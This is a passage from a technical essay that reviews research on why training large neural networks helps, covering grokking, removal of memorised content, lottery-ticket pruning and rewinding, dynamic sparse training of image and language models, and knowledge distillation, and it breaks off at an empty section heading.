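The storage explanation could be right even if a large network has no idle weights, because a large network that uses all its weights stores more information than a small one that does the same. But shrinking the large network would then remove information it was using. The final network benefits only if engineers can remove the information it no longer needs and keep what that information helped it learn.

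### Grokking

In some experiments, networks memorise their training examples long before they find a general rule, a pattern called grokking. It is best known from modular arithmetic, in which numbers start again from zero on reaching a fixed limit. In arithmetic modulo 7, for example, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 2 × 5 = 10, which is 3 more than 7. A network that trains on half of all such problems may soon answer those correctly while failing on the rest. After many more passes through the same problems, it suddenly gets the others right too.

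This seems to fit the storage explanation, in which the network first stores the examples and then extracts the rule from them. But the network could also develop the rule separately, alongside the stored answers.

*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* gives evidence that memorising first is unnecessary. Its experiments trained networks of many widths on modular division and, for comparison, on the same amount of data with random answers. For division modulo 113, the training set has 6,328 problems. Storing that many random answers takes about 43,000 bits, or about 55,000 parameters at the measured 0.785 bits per parameter.

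For several such datasets, networks slightly too small to store every answer could still learn to divide, so they must have found something more compact than a list of answers. Somewhat larger networks had room for the whole list but still learned the rule without delay. Grokking began only at sizes where a network could memorise random answers about as quickly as it could learn the rule. Across ten versions of the task, comparing these two speeds almost perfectly predicted the order of the sizes at which grokking began, but the actual sizes were typically about a third smaller than predicted.

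Size matters here because it speeds up memorising so much. If f is the share of a network's capacity that the random answers would fill, the number of epochs it took to memorise them was roughly

12 · e^(11.1 f)

This gives about 3,100 epochs for memorising when the answers would fill half the network, and about 190 in a network twice as large, where they would fill a quarter. Doubling the size only roughly halved the time needed to learn the rule. Large networks may therefore memorise first simply because they do it faster, and the stored answers may not help them learn the rule.

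The smaller networks found the rule without a memorising stage, which counts against Dullien's suggestion, as a general account, that networks find general rules after memorising their data. The experiments don't settle what happens in the larger networks, because the measured time to learn the rule may include some memorising and they didn't separate the two processes.

Other research reviewed in the same paper suggests that the rule develops alongside the stored answers. According to Varma and colleagues, one part of the network quickly learns to store answers while another slowly learns to calculate them. The second part can produce the same outputs with smaller weights, so weight decay, a penalty on large weights, gradually favours it. Minegishi and colleagues extracted sparse subnetworks from networks that had grokked, reset them to their initial weights and trained them again, and the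 subnetworks learned with much less delay. A long period of memorising is unnecessary once the right connections are known, although the choice of connections carries information from the first training run.

Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck Through Neural Collapse Emergence*, relate the late improvement to changes in the network's last hidden layer. After the network has fitted the training data, that layer's responses to examples of the same class keep moving closer together, more slowly than the fitting and at a rate that depends on the strength of weight decay. The tighter clusters are easier to separate. With two classes, if each cluster's centre lies a distance d on the correct side of the boundary and its variance is V, the error rate is at most 1/(1 + d²/V). For d = 1, reducing V from 1 to 0.1 lowers this limit from 50 to 9 per cent.

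Sakamoto and Sato also proved that the tightening limits how much the hidden layer can reveal about an input beyond its class. Better generalisation therefore goes with discarding detail. However, this result applies only to the network's response to the current image, so the weights could still contain details of past examples.

A more basic limitation of grokking as evidence for storage is that the networks see the same training problems in every epoch, so they never depend on stored copies. A better test would let a network memorise one set of problems, replace them with others before it found the rule, and check whether the first set still helped.

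### Removing memorised content

If stored examples are only a stage in learning, engineers should be able to remove them afterwards without destroying the general skill. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues did something close to this in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) by measuring how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in different directions.

A memorised example usually makes the loss very sensitive in a direction of its own, while a general skill makes it moderately sensitive in a direction that many examples share. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1 for each of 1,000 examples, and another has a curvature of 100 for one example and 0 for the rest. Averaged over all examples, the first direction has a curvature of 1 and the second 0.1. Removing the directions with low average curvature should therefore mostly remove memorised content.

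Merullo and colleagues removed such directions from three layers of a language model with 7 billion parameters. They then compared its scores with those of the original model:

| Ability | Score as a share of the original |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts without a text | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

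In one arithmetic problem, the edited model repeated the original's reasoning word for word but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. It retained common facts, such as a country's largest city, much better than rare ones. Its accuracy at naming companies' chief executives fell by 78 per cent.

The results help with the dispute about spare room because they show that the removed directions were in use. These directions were unimportant for logical reasoning, but they held facts, arithmetic and memorised text, and removing them raised the model's perplexity on a general collection of text from 19.0 to 22.8.

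Merullo and colleagues applied the same method to an image classifier trained with random labels on a tenth of the images. Before the edit, the classifier repeated 82 per cent of those labels. Afterwards, it repeated only 3.5 per cent and gave the true class for two thirds of the mislabelled images, while its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0 to 71.7 per cent. The classifier had evidently learned to recognise the mislabelled objects as well as storing their wrong labels.

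General skills can survive the removal of memorised content, as the storage explanation requires, but they would survive just as well if they had never depended on that content. To show that they did depend on it, researchers would have to remove the content during training, before the skill appeared, and find that the network then learned the skill more slowly or not at all.

### Faster learning without stored content

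If a network relearns forgotten material faster than it learns equally difficult new material, it must still store something from the earlier training. Ger and Barak showed how such a trace could stay hidden. They built two linear networks with identical outputs but different internal weights, and when they trained both on the same task, only one went through a long plateau. However, they chose the differences by hand. Huang and colleagues' wider networks made better progress on a task that returned after a break, but this could be because they had forgotten less. Neither experiment shows whether larger networks relearn forgotten material faster.

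Faster relearning wouldn't prove that a network had stored anything useful about the task. *Less Data, Faster Training* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) found that networks learned some problems faster if they first trained on a small set of examples with random labels, which contained no information about the real task. Any relearning experiment therefore needs a comparison with networks that had the same amount of earlier training on unrelated material.

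### Repeating and replaying the data

The storage explanation also predicts that extra size should matter most in single-pass training and less when examples come back.

The random-label result comes from a study by Liu, Goel and colleagues, which found that networks sometimes learn with less computation when they train repeatedly on a small dataset than when they train on a larger one. One task was to learn a sparse parity that depends on six of 20 input bits. A network learned it in 1,500 steps with 16,384 examples, but needed more than 2,000 steps with all 1,048,576 possible inputs. Each step used the whole dataset, so training on the smaller one took about a hundredth of the computation.

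The speed-up was largest in narrow networks, as the storage explanation predicts. But every training step in this experiment used the whole dataset, whether small or large, so the networks never had to store information about some examples while training on others.

Liu, Goel and colleagues attribute the speed-up to the balance between layers. The output layer starts with small weights, which weakens the gradient that reaches the input layer, where the network has to find the six bits that matter. A small dataset has stronger chance correlations between inputs and labels, with strength proportional to 1/√N for N examples. These correlations make the output layer grow sooner, which speeds up learning in the input layer. Random labels have the same effect. When the researchers adjusted the layers' starting weights or learning rates directly, the benefit of the small dataset shrank and sometimes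 disappeared. They don't expect the effect in most ordinary text, though it might matter for structured tasks such as formal reasoning.

*Repetition Mismatch* (2026) summarises earlier findings that, with a fixed amount of computation, training a language model on the same data up to about four times works as well as using new data. Further repetition helps less. This fits Brown and colleagues' conjecture about repeated passes.

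According to the same summary, larger models are more likely to overfit when training repeats a small dataset many times. Li and colleagues saw this when they cut their training text to 1 per cent. Heavy repetition can thus reduce the advantage of size by making the large model worse, whereas the storage explanation predicts that the small model will get better.

Engineers can also replay selected past examples during training. Tirumala and colleagues returned the held-out text to a model at regular intervals. The lowest share of its tokens that the model predicted correctly between replays rose by only about 0.1 percentage points. Showing the model the text several times before resuming ordinary training raised that minimum by about one percentage point. They tested this on a model with 125 million parameters and didn't report whether replay helps small models more than large ones.

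None of these studies directly tests the prediction about size and repetition. Researchers could do so by training small and large networks on a single pass through the data, then training identical networks for the same number of steps with earlier examples mixed back in (replay). They would have to tune each layer's learning rate separately for every network, so that replay couldn't help merely by rebalancing the layers, and stop training before the large networks overfitted. If storage is the reason size helps, replay should improve the small networks more than the large ones, especially on questions that combine early and late examples.

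## What pruning experiments show

None of the memory experiments described so far shows a network using stored details to learn something later. Pruning experiments test what the finished small network got from the large one. After dense training, researchers can keep the mask, the weights or both, replace the rest with random choices, and train again. If the mask alone is enough, dense training helped only by finding good connections, but if the small network needs the weights too, dense training also provided useful weight values.

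### Winning tickets

The lottery ticket procedure keeps the mask and discards everything that training did to the weights:

1. Give the dense network random weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Delete the smallest 20 per cent of the remaining weights in each layer, or 10 per cent in the output layer.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their saved values and go back to step 2.

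About 21 per cent of the weights remain after seven rounds of pruning, and less than 4 per cent after fifteen. Frankle and Carbin applied the procedure to a network with 266,000 weights that recognises handwritten digits. With 21 per cent of its weights, the pruned network reached its lowest validation loss (the loss on examples held back from training) 38 per cent sooner than the unpruned one. With 13.5 per cent, it was about 0.3 percentage points more accurate than the unpruned network, and its accuracy did not fall back to that network's level until only 3.6 per cent of the weights remained.

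The main control kept the mask but gave the surviving weights new random values. These networks began to lose accuracy at about 21 per cent of the original size. At that size they took 2.5 times as long as the winning tickets to reach their lowest validation loss and were half a percentage point less accurate. Networks with random masks also did worse as they became sparser. On three small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, winning tickets learned up to 3.5 times as fast as the dense networks. In two of the three, moderate pruning didn't hurt accuracy even with new random weights, so a good mask may help by itself.

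The saved weights are random and contain no information about the training data, so anything a winning ticket gets from the data must come through the mask. The mask keeps the weights that grew large from one particular starting point, which would explain why it works less well with any other.

### Weights from early in training

The procedure fails on larger networks. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) pruned VGG-16 to 1.5 per cent of its weights. The full network was 93.7 per cent accurate on CIFAR-10. The pruned network reached 90.9 per cent when trained from its original starting weights and 91.0 per cent from new random ones, so the original weights gave no advantage.

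Rewinding solves the problem by resetting the surviving weights to their values at step k of the dense training, rather than to their starting values. If k is large enough, the pruned network matches the full one.

To find out why, the researchers tested whether two training runs from the same point end in the same low-loss region. They copied a network at step k and trained both copies to the end, with the examples in different random orders and different random alterations to the images. They then measured the error E of 30 mixtures of the two final sets of weights, W₁ and W₂:

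instability = maximum over α of E(αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂) − ½(E(W₁) + E(W₂))

where α runs from 0 to 1. Suppose both copies end with an error of 8 per cent. If no mixture does worse, the instability is zero and nothing separates the two solutions. If the halfway mixture has an error of 90 per cent, which is what guessing among ten classes gives, the instability is 82 points and a high ridge lies between them. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues called a network stable when the figure was below 2 points.

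| Network | Dense network becomes stable | Pruned network becomes stable |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, handwritten digits | at the start | at the start |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 (3% of training) | step 500 (0.8%) |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 (1.6%) | step 1,000 (1.6%) |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | epoch 18 (20%) | epoch 5 (5.5%) |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | epoch 28 (16%) | epoch 6 (3.5%) |

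The heavily pruned networks matched the full ones from about the point when they became stable. Before that, ResNet-20 and VGG-16 couldn't even fit all their training images, but rewinding to a later step brought their training error down to zero. Apart from LeNet, networks with random masks or new random weights never became stable at these sparsities.

A likely reason is that the mask suits only one region of weight space. It keeps the weights that were large at the end of a particular run, and if training takes the pruned network to a different region, the network may need connections that the mask removed. The experiments show that stability and accuracy occur together, but not that one causes the other.

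Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020), in *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training*, looked at what the early steps contribute. They pruned ResNet-20 and rewound it to step 500, just after its first pass through CIFAR-10. Then they altered the weights before retraining:

- Keeping the signs from step 500 but taking the sizes from the start gave no better results than the original random weights.
- Keeping the sizes from step 500 but taking the signs from the start worked clearly better than that, though not as well as keeping both.
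- Shuffling the weights within each layer removed the benefit of the 500 steps entirely.
- Adding random noise removed it only when the noise was about as large as the spread of the layer's initial weights, or at least half as large.

So the benefit depends on which weight has which value, but not on their exact values. This counts somewhat against the idea that the early weights help by storing fine details of particular images, since noise would probably damage those details first.

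Most of the benefit of early dense training doesn't depend on labels. Researchers first trained a network to recognise how far they had rotated each picture, which needs no labels, and then trained and pruned it as usual. This worked almost as well as the early steps of ordinary training but took about 32 times as long. Training first on random labels didn't help, and more than ten epochs of it made the results worse. Early dense training seems to teach the network general features of the images, which it finds faster with correct labels.

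### Relearning the pruned solution

In *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win*, Evci, Ioannou and colleagues (2020) asked where winning tickets end up after training. They gradually pruned 80 per cent of the weights from a dense ResNet-50 on ImageNet and called the result the pruning solution. They then trained networks with the same mask, starting either from the dense network's weights at about the sixth epoch or from new random weights.

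| | From early dense weights | From new random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75.7% | 71.2% |
| Distance from the pruning solution after training | 39 | 216 |
| Images on which it disagrees with the pruning solution | 9.4% | 20.3% |
| Gain from combining five such networks | 0.5 points | 2.9 points |

The pruning solution had an accuracy of 75.6 per cent. Loss did not rise along a straight line between its weights and those of a trained winning ticket, but it did rise along the line to a network trained from random weights. Two networks pruned from separate dense runs disagreed on 16.2 per cent of images, so the winning tickets agree with their source much more closely than their accuracy alone would explain. The pattern was the same on handwritten digits, where the tickets started from the original random weights.

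Evci, Ioannou and colleagues concluded that winning tickets succeed by relearning the pruning solution. The tickets start training in the region that leads to that solution, and the mask has removed the connections that the solution doesn't use. This makes winning tickets much weaker evidence that a small network can do without a large one, because the large network had already found the solution that the mask and early weights lead back to.

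The finding fits the optimisation explanation well, because a dense network could reach the good region and a sparse one could then stay in it. It is also consistent with the storage explanation, under which dense training should find something that the small network would miss on its own.

### Masks chosen before training

If engineers could pick a good mask before training, they would not need the dense network at all. Among the methods for doing this, SNIP and GraSP use a few gradient calculations on real data to judge which connections matter, while SynFlow uses only the untrained network. *No Free Prune* (Kumar, Luo and Sellke, 2024) summarises a 2020 comparison by Frankle and others, in which all three barely beat random masks and did much worse than deleting the smallest weights after training. Using data at the start brought no advantage. Results improved smoothly when the experimenters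 applied the same methods later in training, so the main problem was applying them too early.

Some of the difficulty in training sparse networks comes from how their weights are initialized. Engineers usually set the spread of the initial weights to suit a dense layer. If a layer keeps only a fifth of its connections, the variance of the signal passing through it also falls to about a fifth, and after ten such layers almost none is left. Evci, Ioannou and colleagues adjusted the spread for each neuron's actual number of inputs, which raised the accuracy of a sparse VGG-16 from 52 to 63 per cent. For a sparse ResNet-50, whose design already keeps signals at a steady size, the correction made no difference, and the network remained less accurate than pruned versions.

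Kumar and colleagues explain the gap by how much a mask depends on the data. They define an effective parameter count, which, leaving out logarithmic factors, is

p_eff = I(m; D) + E[number of surviving weights]

Here I(m; D) is the mutual information, in bits, between the mask m and the training data D, and E is an average over training sets. A mask learned from data is itself a list of parameters, each either 0 or 1. A mask chosen independently of the data adds nothing to the count.

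A mask can hold a lot of information. The table gives the maximum for a network with a million weights, calculated as the logarithm of the number of possible masks of that size.

| Share of weights kept | Surviving weights | Most the mask can record | Bits per surviving weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500,000 | 1,000,000 bits | 2.0 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 469,000 bits | 4.7 |
| 5% | 50,000 | 286,000 bits | 5.7 |
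| 1% | 10,000 | 81,000 bits | 8.1 |

The theorem concerns networks that fit noisy labels. Suppose there are n training examples with d inputs each, and the network's training error is below the level of the noise by an amount ε. Then, with high probability, its steepness (the most its output can change per unit change in the input) is at least about

ε √(nd / p_eff)

A network with too few effective parameters can fit the noise, but only with a function whose output changes sharply between nearby inputs. Such a function is unlikely to be reliable on new examples. Halving the minimum steepness requires four times as many effective parameters. Bubeck and Sellke proved an earlier version of this result using the ordinary parameter count, and Kumar and colleagues extended it to sparse networks.

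The proof starts from the fact that a network's training error can fall below the noise level only if its outputs correlate with the noise in the labels. A smooth function of many inputs stays close to its average almost everywhere, so one chosen without seeing the labels can correlate with their noise only slightly. Choosing the function after seeing the labels allows more correlation, but how much more is limited by the information the choice contains about the data. That information is at most the information in the mask plus what the surviving weights can hold.

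This would explain why good masks exist at the start of training though nobody can find them without a lot of computation. A good mask has to contain information about the data, and methods that choose the mask before training can include little of it. Kumar and colleagues assume, but don't prove, that masks from trained networks contain much more. The size of the benefit is also uncertain, because the full formula counts each surviving weight as several bits, depending on how precisely it must be set. At 16 bits per weight, the best possible mask that keeps 5 per cent of the weights would raise the effective parameter count by only about a third.

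### Experiments on what masks contain

Calculating a mask's mutual information with the data exactly is practical only for tiny networks. Kumar and colleagues did this for networks with 21 weights and six training examples. Masks chosen after training contained more information about the data than masks chosen at the start. However, heavy pruning removed whole layers from these small networks, so the researchers doubt that the result is representative.

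For somewhat larger networks, Kumar and colleagues used memorisation as a substitute. They pruned networks with two hidden layers by several methods and measured how much of a noisy training set each could fit. One training set had 30 random points with random labels, and another had pictures of clothes with heavy noise. At equal sparsity, the networks produced by repeated rounds of training and pruning memorised the most. The researchers attribute the difference to information in the mask. These masks could also make training easier, since a network that gets stuck during training memorises less too.

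In another test, a network learned from noisy outputs of a second network. Its correlation with the noise rose during each round of training and dropped after each round of pruning. This pattern held until only about a tenth of the weights remained. Adding noise to the gradients made the correlation disappear. Kumar and colleagues suggest that pruning in rounds works better than pruning all at once because training can replace more parameters with information in each round.

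These results support the general claim that dense training passes on information about the data, partly through the choice of connections. They don't show that the network had to hold this information until its use became clear. Fitting the noise in a label lowers the training loss immediately, so gradient descent can favor it from the start. The effective parameter count also doesn't depend on the order of events. As Kumar and colleagues point out, one could in principle train every possible sparse network on the data and keep the best, and the winning mask would contain just as much information. That search would take impractically long, but it wouldn't require a large parameter vector at any point.

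The theorem also doesn't apply to large language models, where the storage explanation is most plausible. It requires a network to fit its training data below the noise level, and Kumar and colleagues note that these models, which see each piece of text only once, don't do this. They suspect a similar result holds for such models, but proving it would take a different method.

### One cycle of dynamic sparse training

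Networks that are never dense pose a stronger challenge to the storage explanation. Dynamic sparse training starts with a random mask and changes it during training, while keeping the number of active connections constant. Pruning methods inherit their connections from a dense network, whereas dynamic sparse training learns connections and weights together (*When Data Is Scarce*, 2026).

Mostafa and Wang (2019), in *Parameter Efficient Training of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks by Dynamic Sparse Reparameterization*, repeat this cycle every few hundred steps:

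1. Train the active weights as usual.
2. Delete every active weight whose absolute value is below a threshold.
3. Activate the same number of connections at random, with their weights at zero. Layers that kept more weights receive more of the new ones.
4. Raise or lower the threshold so that the next cycle deletes about the intended number.

Suppose a layer has six possible connections and the weights (0.8, –, −0.05, –, 0.3, –), where a dash marks an inactive connection. With a threshold of 0.1, the program deletes the third weight and activates, say, the sixth, giving (0.8, –, –, –, 0.3, 0). The new weight doesn't change the output at first, but it now receives a gradient. If it grows past the threshold by the next cycle, the program keeps it.

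Mostafa and Wang trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with 80 or 90 per cent of the weights in its sparse layers inactive at any time, changing which weights were inactive during training. The network reached 73.3 per cent accuracy with 80 per cent inactive and 71.6 per cent with 90 per cent inactive. Pruning a dense network to the same sizes gave 73.2 and 70.3 per cent, and the full dense network reached 74.9. Networks whose inactive weights were chosen at random and kept fixed reached only 71.6 and 67.8 per cent, despite training for twice as many epochs. Small dense networks of equal size also did worse.

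Mostafa and Wang tested whether the method works simply because it finds a good mask. They took the final mask, reset the weights and trained again without changing any connections. Even with twice the epochs, the network fell clearly short of the original result. On CIFAR-10, it made no significant difference whether the weights started from their original initial values or from new random ones. The final structure and the initial values together were not enough to reproduce the result, so something that happened during training mattered too.

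Moving connections matters most early in training. When Mostafa and Wang stopped moving connections after some initial epochs and trained only the weights, the network did as well as when they kept moving them to the end. This fits the results on rewinding. In both cases, a sparse network can finish training with a fixed mask if it starts from partly trained weights that suit the mask, but the mask and the initial weights alone are not enough.

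### Connections tried over time

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Do We Actually Need Dense Over-Parameterization?*, argue that what counts is how many connections a network tries over the whole of training. They measure this as

R = number of different connections ever active / number of possible connections

Suppose a network has 1,000 possible connections and keeps 100 active at a time. If each of 50 updates replaces ten active connections with ones that have never been used, the network will have used 600 connections by the end, so R = 0.6, even though no more than 100 were active at once. Liu, Yin and colleagues call this "in-time over-parameterisation".

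Trying a new connection helps only if its weight has time to grow. Updating the connections more often raises R, and in tests on small image datasets this improved accuracy up to a point. When updates came every 10 or 30 steps, some networks tried every possible connection but did worse than networks whose connections never changed, because the program deleted new weights before they could become useful.

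Longer training avoids this conflict. With a suitable interval and more epochs, the sparse networks kept improving as R rose and eventually beat the dense ones, which gained nothing from extra epochs. In a control, the researchers trained for just as long but stopped changing connections after the usual number of epochs. Accuracy rose by less, so the extra time alone doesn't fully explain the improvement.

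The ImageNet experiment used RigL, a method that activates the connections with the largest gradients instead of random ones. RigL was tuned to try more connections, partly by using smaller batches, which allow more updates. The dense ResNet-50 used for comparison was 76.8 per cent accurate.

| Training method | 80% of weights inactive | 90% inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed random mask | 72.1% | 67.7% |
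| Gradual pruning of a dense network | 75.6% | 73.9% |
| RigL | 75.1% | 73.0% |
| RigL, tuned to try more connections | 75.8% | 73.8% |
| The same, trained twice as long | 76.9% | 75.5% |

In the last row, the networks tried 97 and 89 per cent of all connections. The less sparse one matched the dense network's accuracy with 84 per cent of its training computation. In the same comparison, activating connections at random gave accuracies of only 72.9 and 69.6 per cent. However, RigL has to calculate the gradient for every possible connection at each update, so it briefly uses a gradient vector as large as the dense network's.

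The link between R and accuracy can be weak. In one test with a sparse ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, more frequent updates raised R from 0.11 to 0.35, but accuracy rose only from 93.5 to 93.8 per cent. The number of connections tried is probably not the whole explanation.

### How the explanations account for it

Dynamic sparse training fits the optimisation explanation. A network that has run out of downhill directions gets new ones when its connections change, so it can use many of the directions open to a dense network without having them all at once. Evci, Ioannou and colleagues found signs of this in RigL, whose updates made the gradient larger and created new directions in which the loss curves downwards. But when they reversed the rule and activated the connections with the smallest gradients, ResNet-50 still reached 73.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 74.4 per cent for ordinary RigL and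 72.9 per cent for random activation. Larger gradients therefore can't be the only benefit.

The results are hard to reconcile with the storage explanation, because deleting a weight erases whatever it recorded, yet these networks perform nearly as well as dense ones. But training reused the same images in every epoch, so the results don't settle whether the explanation holds when each image is used only once.

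These results also limit how much the estimation explanation can account for. According to that explanation, the connections a sparse network lacks should disturb its estimates of those it has, because it never fits all the signal at once. The disturbance may have been small in these networks because their active connections already covered most of the signal. Liu, Yin and colleagues also found a smaller gap between training and test accuracy in sparse networks than in dense ones, which suggests that any remaining disturbance didn't lead to more overfitting.

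### Sparse training of language models

Language models are a better test because they can train on new text at every step. Until recently, dynamic sparse training worked badly on them. *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the loss jumped every time the program changed the connections, and traced most of the problem to the optimiser.

Adam divides a running average of a weight's gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. For a newly activated weight, both averages start at zero. With the usual settings, after one gradient g they are 0.1g and 0.001g², so the weight moves by

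η × 0.1g / √(0.001g²) ≈ 3.2η

in the direction that lowers the loss, where η is the learning rate. The step is this long however small the gradient is, whereas established weights usually move by less than η. Thousands of new weights taking such steps together disrupt the network.

Their method, SMET, restarts Adam's step counter for each new weight to correct the averages, and raises the weight's learning rate from zero over ten steps. It also uses a higher learning rate throughout, which it sets by dividing the dense network's rate by the square root of the share of active connections. Xiao and colleagues compared several methods on a model with 350 million possible parameters and 2.6 billion tokens of web text. The table gives perplexity, where lower is better.

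| Share of connections active | 50% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed mask | 22.90 | 23.55 | 25.40 | 27.44 |
| Random changes, ordinary Adam | 24.71 | 26.38 | 27.87 | 28.96 |
| Random changes, gentler start for new weights | 22.52 | 24.08 | 25.59 | 27.67 |
| The same with a higher learning rate (SMET) | 21.61 | 22.93 | 23.93 | 25.85 |

Xiao and colleagues adjusted the learning rate only for dynamic methods. Without that adjustment, changing the connections did slightly worse than a fixed mask at three of the four levels (third row). These figures therefore don't show that trying more connections helps a language model. The paper presents SMET as a clear improvement on both fixed masks and earlier dynamic methods, but a fixed mask with a higher learning rate might do as well.

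The comparison with dense training matters more for the storage explanation. After 13.1 billion tokens, a sparse model with a billion possible parameters reached a perplexity of 15.61, against 15.56 for a dense one. At 130 million parameters, the sparse model reached 25.21 and the dense one 25.08. SMET can store gradients and Adam's averages for active connections only, so the information can't be stored in the optimiser. The text collection is much larger than the amount used in training, so the models probably saw each text only once.

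This is the strongest evidence so far that single-pass training doesn't need a dense parameter vector, at least for predicting ordinary text. But Xiao and colleagues took the dense results from an earlier paper, so very small differences from those results mean little. Perplexity, like the tests Xu and colleagues gave their pruned models, may also depend little on connections between distant documents. Having few active connections was also a larger disadvantage in smaller models. Their scarcer storage could explain this, but other explanations predict it too.

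Researchers are also looking for sparse patterns that ordinary hardware can run quickly. Xiao and colleagues found that activating and deleting whole blocks of weights raised perplexity by only about a point in their billion-parameter model, even with fairly large blocks. *Dynamic Sparse Training of Diagonally Sparse Networks* (2025) keeps weights along diagonals of each matrix. In GPT-2 models with 40 to 90 per cent of their weights inactive, this method gave lower perplexity than other dynamic methods, especially at high sparsity.

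### OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers

OpenAI has trained much sparser language models to make their inner workings easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained models on Python code, leaving as few as one weight in a thousand nonzero. To find the part of a model that performs a simple task, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, they deleted as much of the rest as they could. The parts they found were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same loss.

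These models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues attribute this partly to neurons that stop responding during training and to a method that doesn't explore different masks efficiently. Hardware is another obstacle, and they don't expect networks with scattered single weights ever to approach the efficiency of dense ones.

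The finished models are extremely sparse, but training starts with every weight active. After each step, the program sets all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, and it gradually lowers the number it keeps. It still calculates gradients and stores both of Adam's averages for every weight, including those set to zero. This method is closer to gradual pruning than to dynamic sparse training, and it can't show whether a small training state would have been enough.

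Gao and colleagues found that making a model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved its predictions of code, which bears on why starting large helps. Each time the number of possible positions doubles, it takes about one more bit to specify where each nonzero weight is, so the mask can hold more of what the model has learned. That agrees with Kumar and colleagues' way of counting parameters. But a larger model also offers more neurons to choose from and more directions in which to train, and the experiment doesn't separate these benefits.

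## What distillation experiments show

Unlike a pruned network, a distilled student usually inherits no connections or weights from the large network, and it has few parameters throughout its training. What the teacher has learned can reach the student only through the teacher's outputs.

The teacher's outputs can carry far more information than labels do. In a task with 100 classes, a label holds at most 6.6 bits, whereas the teacher's 100 logits take up 1,600 bits at 16 bits each. For 50,000 images, the labels hold at most about 332,000 bits and the logits take up 80 million, though many of those 80 million bits may be useless.

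Distillation therefore tests the explanations differently from pruning. If a student does better than the same network trained on labels, training only the small network's parameters was enough to reach the better solution. The large network must have helped by giving the small one something easier or more informative to learn from. The storage explanation can account for this only indirectly, because the student doesn't inherit the traces of old examples in the teacher's surplus weights, only what those traces contributed to the teacher's outputs. According to the estimation explanation, the teacher's outputs should help because they contain less noise than labels.

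### Shallow students of deep teachers

The speech experiment by Ba and Caruana, in which a network with one hidden layer did better by imitating nine deep networks than by learning from labels, was an early result of this kind. Their other networks show that a lack of parameters wasn't the problem:

| Hidden layers | Weights | Learned from | Speech sounds wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, with 8,000 units | 12 million | Labels | 23.1% |
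| One, with 400,000 units | 180 million | Labels | 23.6% |
| Three, with 2,000 units each | 12 million | Labels | 21.9% |
| One, with 8,000 units | 12 million | Nine deep networks | 21.6% |
| One, with 400,000 units | 180 million | Nine deep networks | 20.0% |

The shallow student slightly outperformed a deep network of the same size. Without a teacher, giving the shallow network 15 times as many weights didn't help, so extra parameters don't always make good solutions easier to find. The students also improved as their teachers did, which suggests the students hadn't reached the limit of their capacity.

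Ba and Caruana blamed the training procedure. Shallow networks trained on the labels began to overfit before they had learned an accurate function, and training on the teachers' outputs seemed to prevent this. A teacher can correct some wrong labels and give softer targets where the right answer is uncertain. Both effects are closer to the estimation explanation than to the optimisation one, and Ba and Caruana didn't claim that shallow networks get stuck.

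The result doesn't hold for every task, because for some tasks the small network's architecture is the obstacle. On CIFAR-10, Ba and Caruana used a network with a single convolutional layer, which applies the same small filters all over an image. Learning from a group of deep networks cut its error from 21.8 to 14.2 per cent, but the network also had a million extra unlabelled images. *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?* (2016) concluded that accurate networks for such images need several convolutional layers, even when they learn from very accurate teachers.

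### Students that don't match their teachers

In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues ruled out architecture as an obstacle by giving the student the same one as the teacher, so that the teacher's own weights were a perfect solution to the student's task. They trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100, then trained a second ResNet-20, from new random weights, to match the first one's outputs. The two networks gave the same answer for only 79 per cent of the training images after 300 epochs, and for 83 per cent after 5,000. Switching from SGD to Adam made the match worse.

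The researchers then started the student partway between random weights and the teacher's final weights:

starting weights = λ · (teacher's final weights) + (1 − λ) · (random weights)

With λ at 0.25 or below, training still ended at a poor solution. At 0.375, the student matched the teacher almost perfectly. Gradient descent could therefore reach a solution that matched the teacher, but only when it started close to one.

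Giving students the teacher's initial weights didn't help. They agreed with the teacher on 77.1 per cent of new images, compared with 77.2 per cent for students with unrelated initial weights. This fits the stability tests by Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, in which copies of a ResNet-20 ended up in different low-loss regions if they were trained separately from the very start.

This is strong evidence that optimisation can fail even when a network has enough capacity. It is weaker evidence that larger networks avoid the problem, because the teacher and student were the same size. When Stanton and colleagues distilled groups of networks, larger students matched the groups barely better than smaller ones did. Optimisation also doesn't always fail, since a small network trained on handwritten digits matched its teacher on more than 99 per cent of test images once it had seen enough examples.

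A student that matches its teacher more closely isn't always more accurate. When Stanton and colleagues distilled a ResNet-56 into another ResNet-56, the student was more accurate than its teacher. Adding artificial images to the student's training made it match the teacher more closely but lowered its accuracy. When the teacher was a group of three networks, adding the images slightly raised the student's accuracy. *On the Generalization of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) derives a related limit. If a teacher does much worse on new data than on its training data, a student can have a much smaller gap between the two only by departing further from the teacher.

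### Learning from a half-trained teacher

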